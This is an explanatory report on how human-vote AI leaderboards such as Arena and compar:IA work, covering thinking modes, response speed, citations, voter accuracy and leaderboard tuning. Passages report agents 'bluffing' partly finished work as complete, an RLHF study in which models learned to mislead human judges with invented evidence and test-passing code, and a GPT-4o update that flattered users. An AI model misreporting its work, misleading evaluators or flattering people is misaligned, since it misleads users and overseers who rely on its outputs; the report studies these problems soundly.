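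In Arena's hard-prompt ranking that day, only 31 points separated first place from fifteenth. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1,518, two points above Claude Fable 5.2. More thinking added only four points for Claude Opus 4.6 and six for Opus 4.7, no more than it had added on the overall text board in September.

Older Claude models did benefit from thinking, though. Showdown's original three pairs placed as follows in the same ranking of 427 models.

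| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 147 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 173 | 153 |

On Showdown, none of these models ranked higher with thinking. Harder prompts probably explain some of the difference, but Arena also has different voters and does not correct for loading time. Thinking also does not help every company's models on hard prompts. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast ranked 24 places below the ordinary version.

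In November 2025 Arena introduced a stricter category, Arena Expert, for the 5.5% of prompts with the greatest depth of reasoning and specificity. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' ratings on expert prompts with their ratings on general ones. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by five points on general prompts, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts, enough to win 65% of battles between them. Google's open Gemma models, which are mostly small, scored 33 to 70 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones.

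The median thinking model rated 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median model without thinking rated 9 points lower. Many of the models without thinking are older, so the gap also reflects other differences between the models. Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts without thinking (85 points, the most of any model) than with it (just over 50). Expert prompts separated the models much better than general ones did, but thinking was only one of the reasons.

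People with professional knowledge also ask harder questions. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) classified more than 580,000 prompts from Scale's chat application. It rated 50.7% of lawyers' prompts about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine at difficulty level 4. Easy questions would dilute the results less in an arena with many such users than in one whose visitors mostly ask about sleep and exercise.

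Professionals and other users also vote differently on the same kind of task. In 32,535 coding battles, Gu and colleagues found that software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 entries higher than other voters did. Two of those entries used thinking and two did not, so the engineers seem to have valued something about these models besides extra thinking. The engineers may have been better at recognizing good code, but they may also have asked for different code.

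### Agent Mode and task success

In 2026 Arena began ranking models on longer tasks in Agent Mode, where a model can run commands, search the web and write files. The site assigns each session to one model at random and records how the work goes, instead of comparing pairs of answers. In the week that Arena analyzed for the launch in June, users gave the agents about 160,000 tasks. Writing and debugging code made up 26% of them, about twice the share of coding on Showdown, and agents used tools more than 16 times in the average session.

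For each measure of success, a model's score is

improvement = average result with this model − average result with a standard mix of models

If users confirmed success on 60% of one model's tasks and 50% of the standard mix's, for example, that model would score +10 percentage points. Random assignment means that every model gets tasks of about the same difficulty, so the difference should reflect the model. The first overall ranking averaged five measures:

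- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise or more complaint
- whether the model fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from errors in its commands
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

Effort makes a clear difference to scores in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores −4.80% at low effort, −1.04% at medium and +2.86% at maximum. It also makes a clear difference in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers about a million coding sessions.

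| Model | Lower setting | Maximum setting | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,315 (high) | 1,380 | $4.71 → $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,244 (high) | 1,329 | $1.55 → $8.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1,190 (medium) | 1,275 | $0.22 → $1.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,232 (medium) | 1,241 | $0.80 → $2.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,034 (low) | 1,122 | $0.01 → $0.13 |

These index points come from measurements of sessions, so they do not give the odds of winning a vote. Still, four of the five models gained 65 points or more from extra effort, on an index where 151 points separated second place from fifteenth. Opus 5.5 took 26 minutes on a typical task at its maximum setting and 9 minutes at high. Users of a chat site would rarely wait that long for an answer to an everyday question.

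The ranking of models changes too. Claude Fable 5.2, which was 14th on hard text prompts, led the Coding Index by 107 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, two points above it on hard prompts, was not in the top 15. But Fable was second in Arena's separate ranking for task completion, eight points behind Sonnet 5.5. Its lead on the index must therefore come from the other measures, which are response to corrections, reliable use of commands, and praise, which is close to an ordinary preference vote.

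Arena has had to redefine two of its measures. Until September 30, the corrections measure counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena realized that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. The command-error measure had a similar flaw because it ignored sessions without errors. Many models changed rank when Arena corrected it in October.

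Task success still depends partly on the user's judgment. Arena found that agents occasionally present partly finished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who does not check the work may mark the task as a success.

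## How the speed of an answer affects votes in the French arena

Slower answers tended to win more votes on Showdown, although people more often assume that speed helps. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) quotes the designers of compar:IA, the French government's arena, as expecting that visitors may see fast answers as "more fluent or reliable" and rate slow ones lower regardless of content. If the designers were right, fast variants would gain blind votes for reasons unrelated to capability.

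Comparing the votes for fast and slow answers cannot isolate the effect of speed, because long answers take longer to write, difficult questions lead to long answers, and reasoning models are both slow and strong. Chen and colleagues needed cases where the timing changed but the answer did not. They used a feature of compar:IA's software, days when AI companies' servers were overloaded, and logs of ordinary ChatGPT use.

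### A lottery between new and stored answers

In March 2026 compar:IA began storing models' first answers to save money. When a visitor asked a model a question that an earlier visitor had asked it, the server chose at random whether to show a stored answer or request a new one, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it. Chen and colleagues call a stored answer shown this way a replay.

The programmers wanted replays to look like answers being written. Their code split a stored answer into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each, so a replay should have taken about three seconds. But a bug cut the pause short whenever the other model produced some text. As a result, the median replay took 0.3 seconds, while the median new answer to the same prompts took 4.3 seconds. The site shows the two answers only once both models have started, so visitors still had to wait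 for the other model to begin. Then one side of the screen filled up at once while the other was usually still being written.

In data from March 16 to May 18, the researchers found 11,699 answers for which the site should have had a stored alternative, and 65% of these were replays. The answers came from 1,077 different prompts. Conversations that included at least one of these answers received only 1,005 decisive votes.

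If the draw was random, replays and new answers should have differed only in delivery. For the same model and prompt, replays were just 1.3% longer than new answers. At least 93% of replays matched an earlier answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public data. Visitors who gave the same prompt to the same model were also alike, whether they got a replay or a new answer. Those who got a replay were 0.3 percentage points more likely to have picked the models themselves, compared with 5.5 points across all prompts in a given week.

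To measure the effect on votes, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

W = β · (R_left − R_right) + adjustments

W is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did. Each R is 1 for a replay and 0 for a new answer. The adjustments are for the week, the pair of models and the prompt. The estimate of β was −25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −34 to −17. So if a replay and a new answer would otherwise split the votes evenly, the replay would get only about 24%. That would put it about 200 points behind on the usual rating scale, far more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text board in early September.

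The simple count also shows a penalty for replays, which won 22% of their 474 decisive votes against new answers. The estimated penalty ranged from 23.7 to 30.3 points, depending on which adjustments and votes the researchers used. A stored answer can be out of date, for example when someone asks for today's date, but the estimate was still 24.7 points when the researchers left out questions that depend on the date.

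### The same text in both forms

Chen and colleagues also compared how each stored text performed as a new answer and as a replay. Every replay had first been shown to an earlier visitor as a new answer, usually within the previous hour or so, and 265 texts received decisive votes in both forms. On average, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched the model write it and 29% when it appeared at once. The comparison is not fully random, because the visitors and the opposing answers differed, but it rules out worse wording as the reason replays lost.

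Voters on compar:IA can attach descriptions to their choice, such as "complete" or "superficial". The table shows the percentage-point change in how often voters used each description when an answer was replayed, relative to the answer beside it.

| Description | Answers to the same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
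| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Every change except the one for "useful" in the first column is outside the margin of error. The increase in "incorrect" stands out because showing a text faster does not make it less accurate. Voters may not have believed that the replay contained an error, since they chose the description along with the vote and may have been looking for a reason to give. A researcher who took these descriptions at face value would still conclude that the answer's content was flawed.

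Formatting, which *What Wins a Vote?* examines in the same arena, cannot explain this effect, and style control would not correct for it, because the same text has the same length, headings and lists however it is shown. To correct for the effect, arenas would have to record how each answer appeared and include that in the rating calculation, or show all answers in the same way.

The effect on compar:IA's leaderboard was probably small. Only about 7% of first answers in those two months were replays, and the same random selection applied to every model. If 7% of one model's answers were replays, each lowering its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, and its rivals had no replays, its average win rate would fall by 1.8 percentage points, or about 13 rating points. The actual difference between models would be smaller because the rivals had replays too.

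### Why an instant answer might lose

People may value an answer more when they can see work going into it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Ryan Buell and Michael Norton built imitation travel and dating websites. Users valued the service more when the site showed its search as they waited than when it returned identical results immediately. Longer waits did not increase that value when the site showed the same work over 10 to 60 seconds.

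Another explanation is that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually. A reader may skim a block that arrives all at once or assume it is a stock reply. In a 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people gave the same texts slightly higher ratings when the words appeared a little faster than average reading speed. That effect was much smaller than the one on compar:IA.

Part of the penalty for replayed answers, which appear instantly, came from showing them beside answers that were still being written. Visitors can give any answer a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both in a pair were new. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay.

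The vote data cannot show whether apparent effort by the model or ease of reading matters more. Chen and colleagues propose showing people the same answer at the same pace and telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. Telling them this should weaken the effect if it comes from apparent effort, but should make no difference if gradual text is just easier to read.

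### Busy days on compar:IA

Replayed answers differ from new ones both in how the text appears and in how long it takes. To isolate the effect of time, Chen and colleagues analyzed 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026 in which both answers were new. The median answer took 20 seconds, and the median wait for the slower of the two answers was 26 seconds.

They defined an answer's slowness as

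slowness = log(actual time) − log(expected time)

where the expected time depends on the model, the month, the length of the answer and the amount of reasoning. A slowness of 0 is normal, and 0.7 means that the answer took about twice as long as expected.

An answer might still be slow because of what it says, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only delays from congestion. They measured congestion by how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. When a company's servers are overloaded, everyone who gets its models waits longer, whatever they asked. Congestion had no detectable relationship with prompt length or people's experience with the site, so it works much like a random delay. It is an imperfect substitute for one because models wrote somewhat less reasoning on busy days, and an overloaded server could also have slowed the website.

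In 80,205 decisive votes, slower answers had no detectable advantage. The ordinary estimate of the effect was close to zero. Based only on delays caused by congestion, the best estimate was that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by −2.0 points, with a range of −5.4 to +1.4. Doubling an answer's length was associated with an increase of nearly 10 points.

This is good evidence that voters don't strongly favor slower answers, but they may still moderately favor faster ones. A loss of 5.4 points equals about 38 rating points, enough to matter on a crowded leaderboard. With a simpler adjustment that ignored which model was on the left, slower answers lost slightly more often. Slow answers also got slightly worse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

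Waiting had a clearer effect on whether visitors asked a second question. About 23% did, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The drop was uneven, as the table shows by comparing slower conversations with the fastest tenth, after adjusting for the models, topic, time and length.

| Conversations, from fastest to slowest | Median wait | Change in share asking a second question |
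|---|---|---|
| Second to eighth tenths | up to 40 seconds | less than half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | −0.9 points |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | −3.6 points |

Most visitors therefore tolerated waits of up to about 40 seconds. The estimate based on congestion alone is about the same size as the overall estimate but only just distinguishable from zero. Comparing the same person's faster and slower conversations gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that impatient people happened to get the slow answers.

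### Waiting in ordinary ChatGPT use

People visit compar:IA to compare models, and they may be more patient there than when they need something done. Chen and colleagues therefore analyzed almost 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025 on WildChat, a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Users chatted with one model at a time and did not vote, so the researchers measured whether they sent another message.

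WildChat users continued the conversation after 39.2% of replies. A reply that took roughly 2.7 times as long as similar ones lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points. The drop was 1.8 points when the estimate used only delays from congestion, measured by how slow the same model was for other users in the same hour. Much of the loss appeared with short delays. Compared with replies in the fastest tenth, users were 1.4 points less likely to continue after those in the second-fastest tenth and only 2.2 points less likely after those in the slowest. The median reply took six seconds, so WildChat users may have been used to faster service than visitors to compar:IA.

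The evidence is weaker for newer models. Congestion clearly reduced further messages to GPT-3.5 models, but for GPT-4 and later models the estimate was a slight increase, well within its margin of error. Further messages are also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because someone may stop when the answer was all they needed or continue when it was wrong. The congestion comparison can still show that delay changes how much people use a chatbot, even when the replies are about equally good.

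### Laboratory studies of waiting

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) controlled how long people waited for a chatbot's answers. They gave 240 American adults a chatbot based on GPT-4o to help with writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. After that, the text always appeared at 25 tokens per second.

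People who waited 2 seconds for answers rated their thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The wait had no detectable effect on ratings for clarity, relevance, understanding or trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% thought it meant the AI was thinking. Others worried that something had gone wrong, especially after 20 seconds.

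These differences are small, and people rated the chatbot only once, after finishing all three tasks, without comparing it with another model. The differences still suggest that a pause before an answer can make it seem more considered. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when congestion lengthened the whole answer, but the two results are compatible, because people may take a pause before the first word as a sign of thinking without seeing slow progress through a long answer the same way.

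Tan and colleagues also found no difference in how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text from the answers. But the participants had agreed to complete three tasks for pay. Visitors to compar:IA and WildChat could leave whenever they liked, so their behavior is a better test of whether waiting makes people give up.

*QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 70 people rated their satisfaction with prepared answers. The answers appeared at 10, 20 or 100 tokens per second, with a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the beginning or partway through. Scores fell sharply at 10 tokens per second. Most people tolerated a 3-second pause, but pauses of 5 and 7 seconds clearly lowered scores.

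Accuracy mattered more than speed. The overall score correlated at 0.93 with people's rating of the content and at 0.47 with their rating of responsiveness. Some of that difference may come from the design, since Guo and colleagues deliberately made half the answers inaccurate. They also asked people to rate responsiveness separately, which would have drawn more attention to speed than a simple vote does.

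Their fastest setting got the best scores, which is hard to square with a simple account of the replay penalty. The English answers were 300 to 400 characters long, so at 100 tokens per second they would have appeared in about a second, not counting the pause. That is not much slower than a replay. The pause may have made the answers seem less automatic, or instant text may bother people mainly when another answer is still appearing beside it. People rating one answer at a time would not have seen that contrast.

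### Why votes can miss the cost of waiting

In the Bradley–Terry model, the expected vote depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so it stays the same if a wait makes both answers equally less appealing. The wait may still lead visitors to close the page without asking anything else, but a leaderboard based only on votes would not show this, however many leave.

When only one model is slow, an arena can also understate how much people value speed in daily use, even if its voters are just as impatient as everyone else. Visitors can't compare two complete answers until the slower one finishes, so the fast model's speed does little to shorten the battle. In ordinary use, a person who chooses the fast model gets the full benefit of its speed.

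Companies that run chatbots can directly observe how response speed affects use. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI shortened two thinking settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". OpenAI gave no figures, and it also saves money when the model thinks less. But its account is first-hand and describes how people responded to a model designed to spend longer on its answers.

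A better-known example has weaker support. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some questions from users on free and low-price plans to a slower reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes a WIRED report in which one unnamed source blamed long waits for a fall in daily users. The article also mentions the high cost of reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) gives the reason as "to maximize choice". These accounts do not establish that impatience caused the change.

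### Instant replays and fast models

The replay result does not mean that voters penalize fast variants. A replay came from the same model as the new answer and appeared almost all at once, while a fast model's answer still appears gradually but starts sooner or appears faster. Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign models to different writing speeds, so they cannot say at what speed an answer starts to look like an instant block. Short answers may come close, since a model writing 300 tokens per second would finish a 100-token answer in a third of a second, about as quickly as the median replay.

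The lottery also covered an unusual set of prompts, because the site could replay an answer only when someone had already asked the same model the same thing. The ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the study. Many were short factual questions, and others were exercises repeated word for word by visitors, many of them probably students. People with a question of their own might read more carefully and care less about how the text appeared. But the penalty was not limited to one-line replies. It was an estimated 48 points for answers over 1,500 characters and 19 points for those under 300, though these estimates are imprecise and a separate test found no clear trend by length.

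These results make it less likely that a strong preference for speed explains why Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro on compar:IA, but they don't rule out a weaker preference. The congestion study compares each model with itself on slower and faster days, and two models can differ in speed by much more than a busy day slows either one.

The results also give some support to using Showdown's ranks, uncorrected for loading time, to judge whether thinking helped Claude. If waiting by itself earns no votes, the slower answers on Showdown probably won for some other reason, such as being better or more complete. But Showdown has different voters and a different design, so this is only an inference from the French data.

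Compar:IA's developers fixed the server on October 12, 2026, so that each answer could appear at its own pace. Replays of stored answers should now take about three seconds, as the developers first intended. If the penalty for replays shrinks in votes cast after that date, the main cause was the text appearing all at once, and arenas could reuse stored answers without much harm by showing them more slowly.

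## Whether voters notice wrong or unsupported answers

Visitors to compar:IA called an answer incorrect more often when it appeared all at once, even though the text was the same, so their judgments of accuracy must have depended partly on something other than the text. This matters for measuring capability because much of a more capable model's advantage is that it answers correctly where a weaker one doesn't. Votes can reward that advantage only if voters can tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds plausible.

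### Citations on Search Arena

An answer should be easiest to check when it links to its sources. On March 18, 2025, Chatbot Arena opened a tab called Search Arena for models that can search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the tab's first seven weeks, which produced 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries. As on the main site, visitors compared two unnamed models on a question of their own. Only 19.3% of prompts asked the models to look up a fact. Most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance, which are harder to check.

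The researchers added features of the answers to the rating model, as LMSYS had done for style control. An increase of one standard deviation in length corresponded to about 58 rating points (a weight of 0.334), and the same increase in the number of citations corresponded to about 36 (a weight of 0.209). To test whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had an AI model split each answer into claims, read the cited pages and judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. For example, a page about a museum's architect is irrelevant to the claim that the museum opens at nine, even if the claim is true.

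Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters rewarded the two almost equally. Contradicting citations had no detectable effect, though 800 conversations may contain too few of them to reveal one.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have won because it covered more of the topic, and an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false. In some of the cases they inspected, the page was loosely related to the claim, or the model had inferred something not quite stated on the page.

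*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of cause and effect. In its experiment, people saw a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

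Search Arena's voters considered more than the number of citations. Reasoning models generally did best, although they cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others with as many citations. In one battle about sports news, an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information beat one that cited Wikipedia. That voter may well have noticed which answer was more useful.

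### Confidence in wrong answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people can spot a wrong answer. The researchers gave 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

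The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.59 means that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
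| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The participants were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence was a much better guide. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third set of responses gave no explanation, only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were correct. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

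People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", and they told right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In an arena, though, a model that admits doubt would probably lose votes to one that is confidently wrong.

This test was harder than an ordinary battle in some ways. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and most participants knew little about the exam subjects. Arena visitors choose their own topics and see two answers, so a disagreement between the two can alert them to a possible error, though they still have to work out which is wrong.

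### Training a model on human approval

If people cannot reliably spot errors, training a model to win their approval might make its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model to predict their ratings.

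The researchers used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the story questions, they tried two rewards, one learned from Chatbot Arena votes and the other from people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which imitated how people check code.

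The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
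| Stories, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers became barely more correct. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

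This result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 blog post published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them off after roughly 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the story. Because the story model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to sound correct instead, and about 98% of the time it chose the same option regardless of the question.

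Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, using a reward learned from human preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human judgments, the programming task or the version with the other reward. The original study is therefore still evidence that a persuasive argument can lead people to accept a wrong answer, even with the story in front of them, but it is much weaker evidence that normal training on human preferences produces such arguments.

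Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that training on approval has already gone wrong in commercial products trained on user feedback.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

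Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. In trials of this kind, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

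OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to hold back future models over concerns about their behavior, even when user trials looked good.

User approval had also helped cause the problem, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and rate it highly, and only later learn that it was bad advice.

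The episode shows that user approval can rise while answers get worse, but OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the update. OpenAI's ordinary tests also missed the problem, so a capability benchmark might not have caught it either. Arena's voters may respond less to flattery, since Liu's study found that it had no detectable effect on their votes.

### Surge AI's audit and Arena's response

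Surge AI, a data-labeling company, reviewed 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has little more than half the area, as the losing answer suggested. In another, the winning answer named the wrong scene for a line in *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer named the right one.

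Surge did not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If it counted only votes for A or B, the voters did slightly worse than a coin toss. Other checks have found much higher agreement. In Miroyan and colleagues' sample of 100 Search Arena votes, three experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. The graduate students in Chiang and colleagues' earlier test agreed with voters 73% to 83% of the time. If Surge also counted cases where only the voter or only the reviewer chose a tie, much of the disagreement may have been over answers of similar quality. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward an error, but not how often.

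Surge also has a commercial interest because it sells expert labeling, which developers have more reason to buy if they stop trusting free public votes. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025).

Some votes on Arena certainly carry no information about accuracy. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the site's votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Visitors picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with about 73% of battles overall. Random votes shrink a model's lead, just as easy prompts do. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that the rankings can become unreliable when as few as 10% of votes are careless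 or malicious.

Arena addressed the underlying problem in July 2026, without mentioning Surge. Arena acknowledged that factual accuracy "may not always be reflected in human preference votes" and introduced an optional ranking that takes accuracy into account. For a sample of battles, AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each checkable claim is true. Arena averages these probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1:

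result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

Here t_A and t_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as the human votes. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an accurate answer and beats an inaccurate one. Arena then fits a single set of ratings to both the votes and the accuracy results, with a default weight of 25% on accuracy.

The agents checked more than 2 million claims. On the text board, answers averaged five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, only about half of five-claim answers would be entirely correct (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the real share higher. Still, both answers must contain an error in many battles, and a careful voter would have to decide which errors matter more.

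According to Arena, the models people preferred were only slightly more accurate. Nearly every company's models became more popular with Arena's voters over time, but only OpenAI's became steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, although voters preferred later ones.

A weak correlation between models doesn't mean that voters ignore errors. A model that refuses to give useful answers can be perfectly accurate and still deserve to lose. The accuracy score also weights all claims equally, so a wrong date in a footnote counts as much as a wrong dose.

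### When voters favor correct answers

Voters do better when a question has a definite answer that they can recognize or check. Some of the best evidence comes from Search Arena, in which Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary text board both with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they could not influence the votes. Overall, the two versions were about level, with 143 votes for the one with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. But on factual questions, voters preferred the version with search, by a margin that would occur by chance about once in 80 tests.

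Since the researchers compared several types of question, one such result could still be a coincidence. On Search Arena itself, however, they matched Gemini without search against all the site's search models, which beat it on factual questions. Chance was very unlikely to explain that result. Visitors there could see citations, which may have helped. Length also had less than half as much weight for factual questions as it did overall.

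Having the relevant source also helps. In an experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations about the same question and could read the background material needed to judge the answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their preferences agreed with an AI model's correctness score 41 times (72%), though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

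Most arena voters have to rely on what they already know. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, in which 12 answers made factual claims and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Most other voters would probably have missed a false claim about comics.

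Results on Arena's expert prompts fit this pattern. In December 2025, LMArena found that versions of GPT-4o rated 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, while OpenAI's newer reasoning models mostly rated higher. These ratings still reflect preferences, and nobody checked the answers. But reasoning models would be unlikely to gain with experts if experts cared only about presentation.

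Even people who know their own material may judge answers by what is easiest to see. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast variant, came third of 12 models in 2,038 votes, behind Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Users most often said they chose an analysis because it was more complete.

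Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges evaluate 500 of the same pairs. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did, and the longer report 11.3% more often. The judges gave more weight to whether the analysis had checked its results and whether the numbers were consistent. But the judges may not have been right more often, because they also favored analyses that used more tools and produced more files. Arena found in September 2026 that LLM judges are also biased toward their own answers, preferring them 70% more often than people do. Better figures may also be a good reason to choose a report for someone who has to present the results.

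## Llama 4 Maverick and tuning for the leaderboard

A company that knows what voters like can tune a model to suit them. Meta did this in April 2025, when it released two open models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented Maverick as unusually good for its price and cited a score of 1,417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, which cost up to ten times as much as the new Llama models. Maverick therefore seemed nearly as good as the best models, even though it was cheap and anyone could download it.

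But that score came from a version people could not download. Meta's fine print described that version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of other models, with frequent emoticons. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked "what time is it?" and got several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, although a model without a clock could have explained in one sentence that it didn't know the time.

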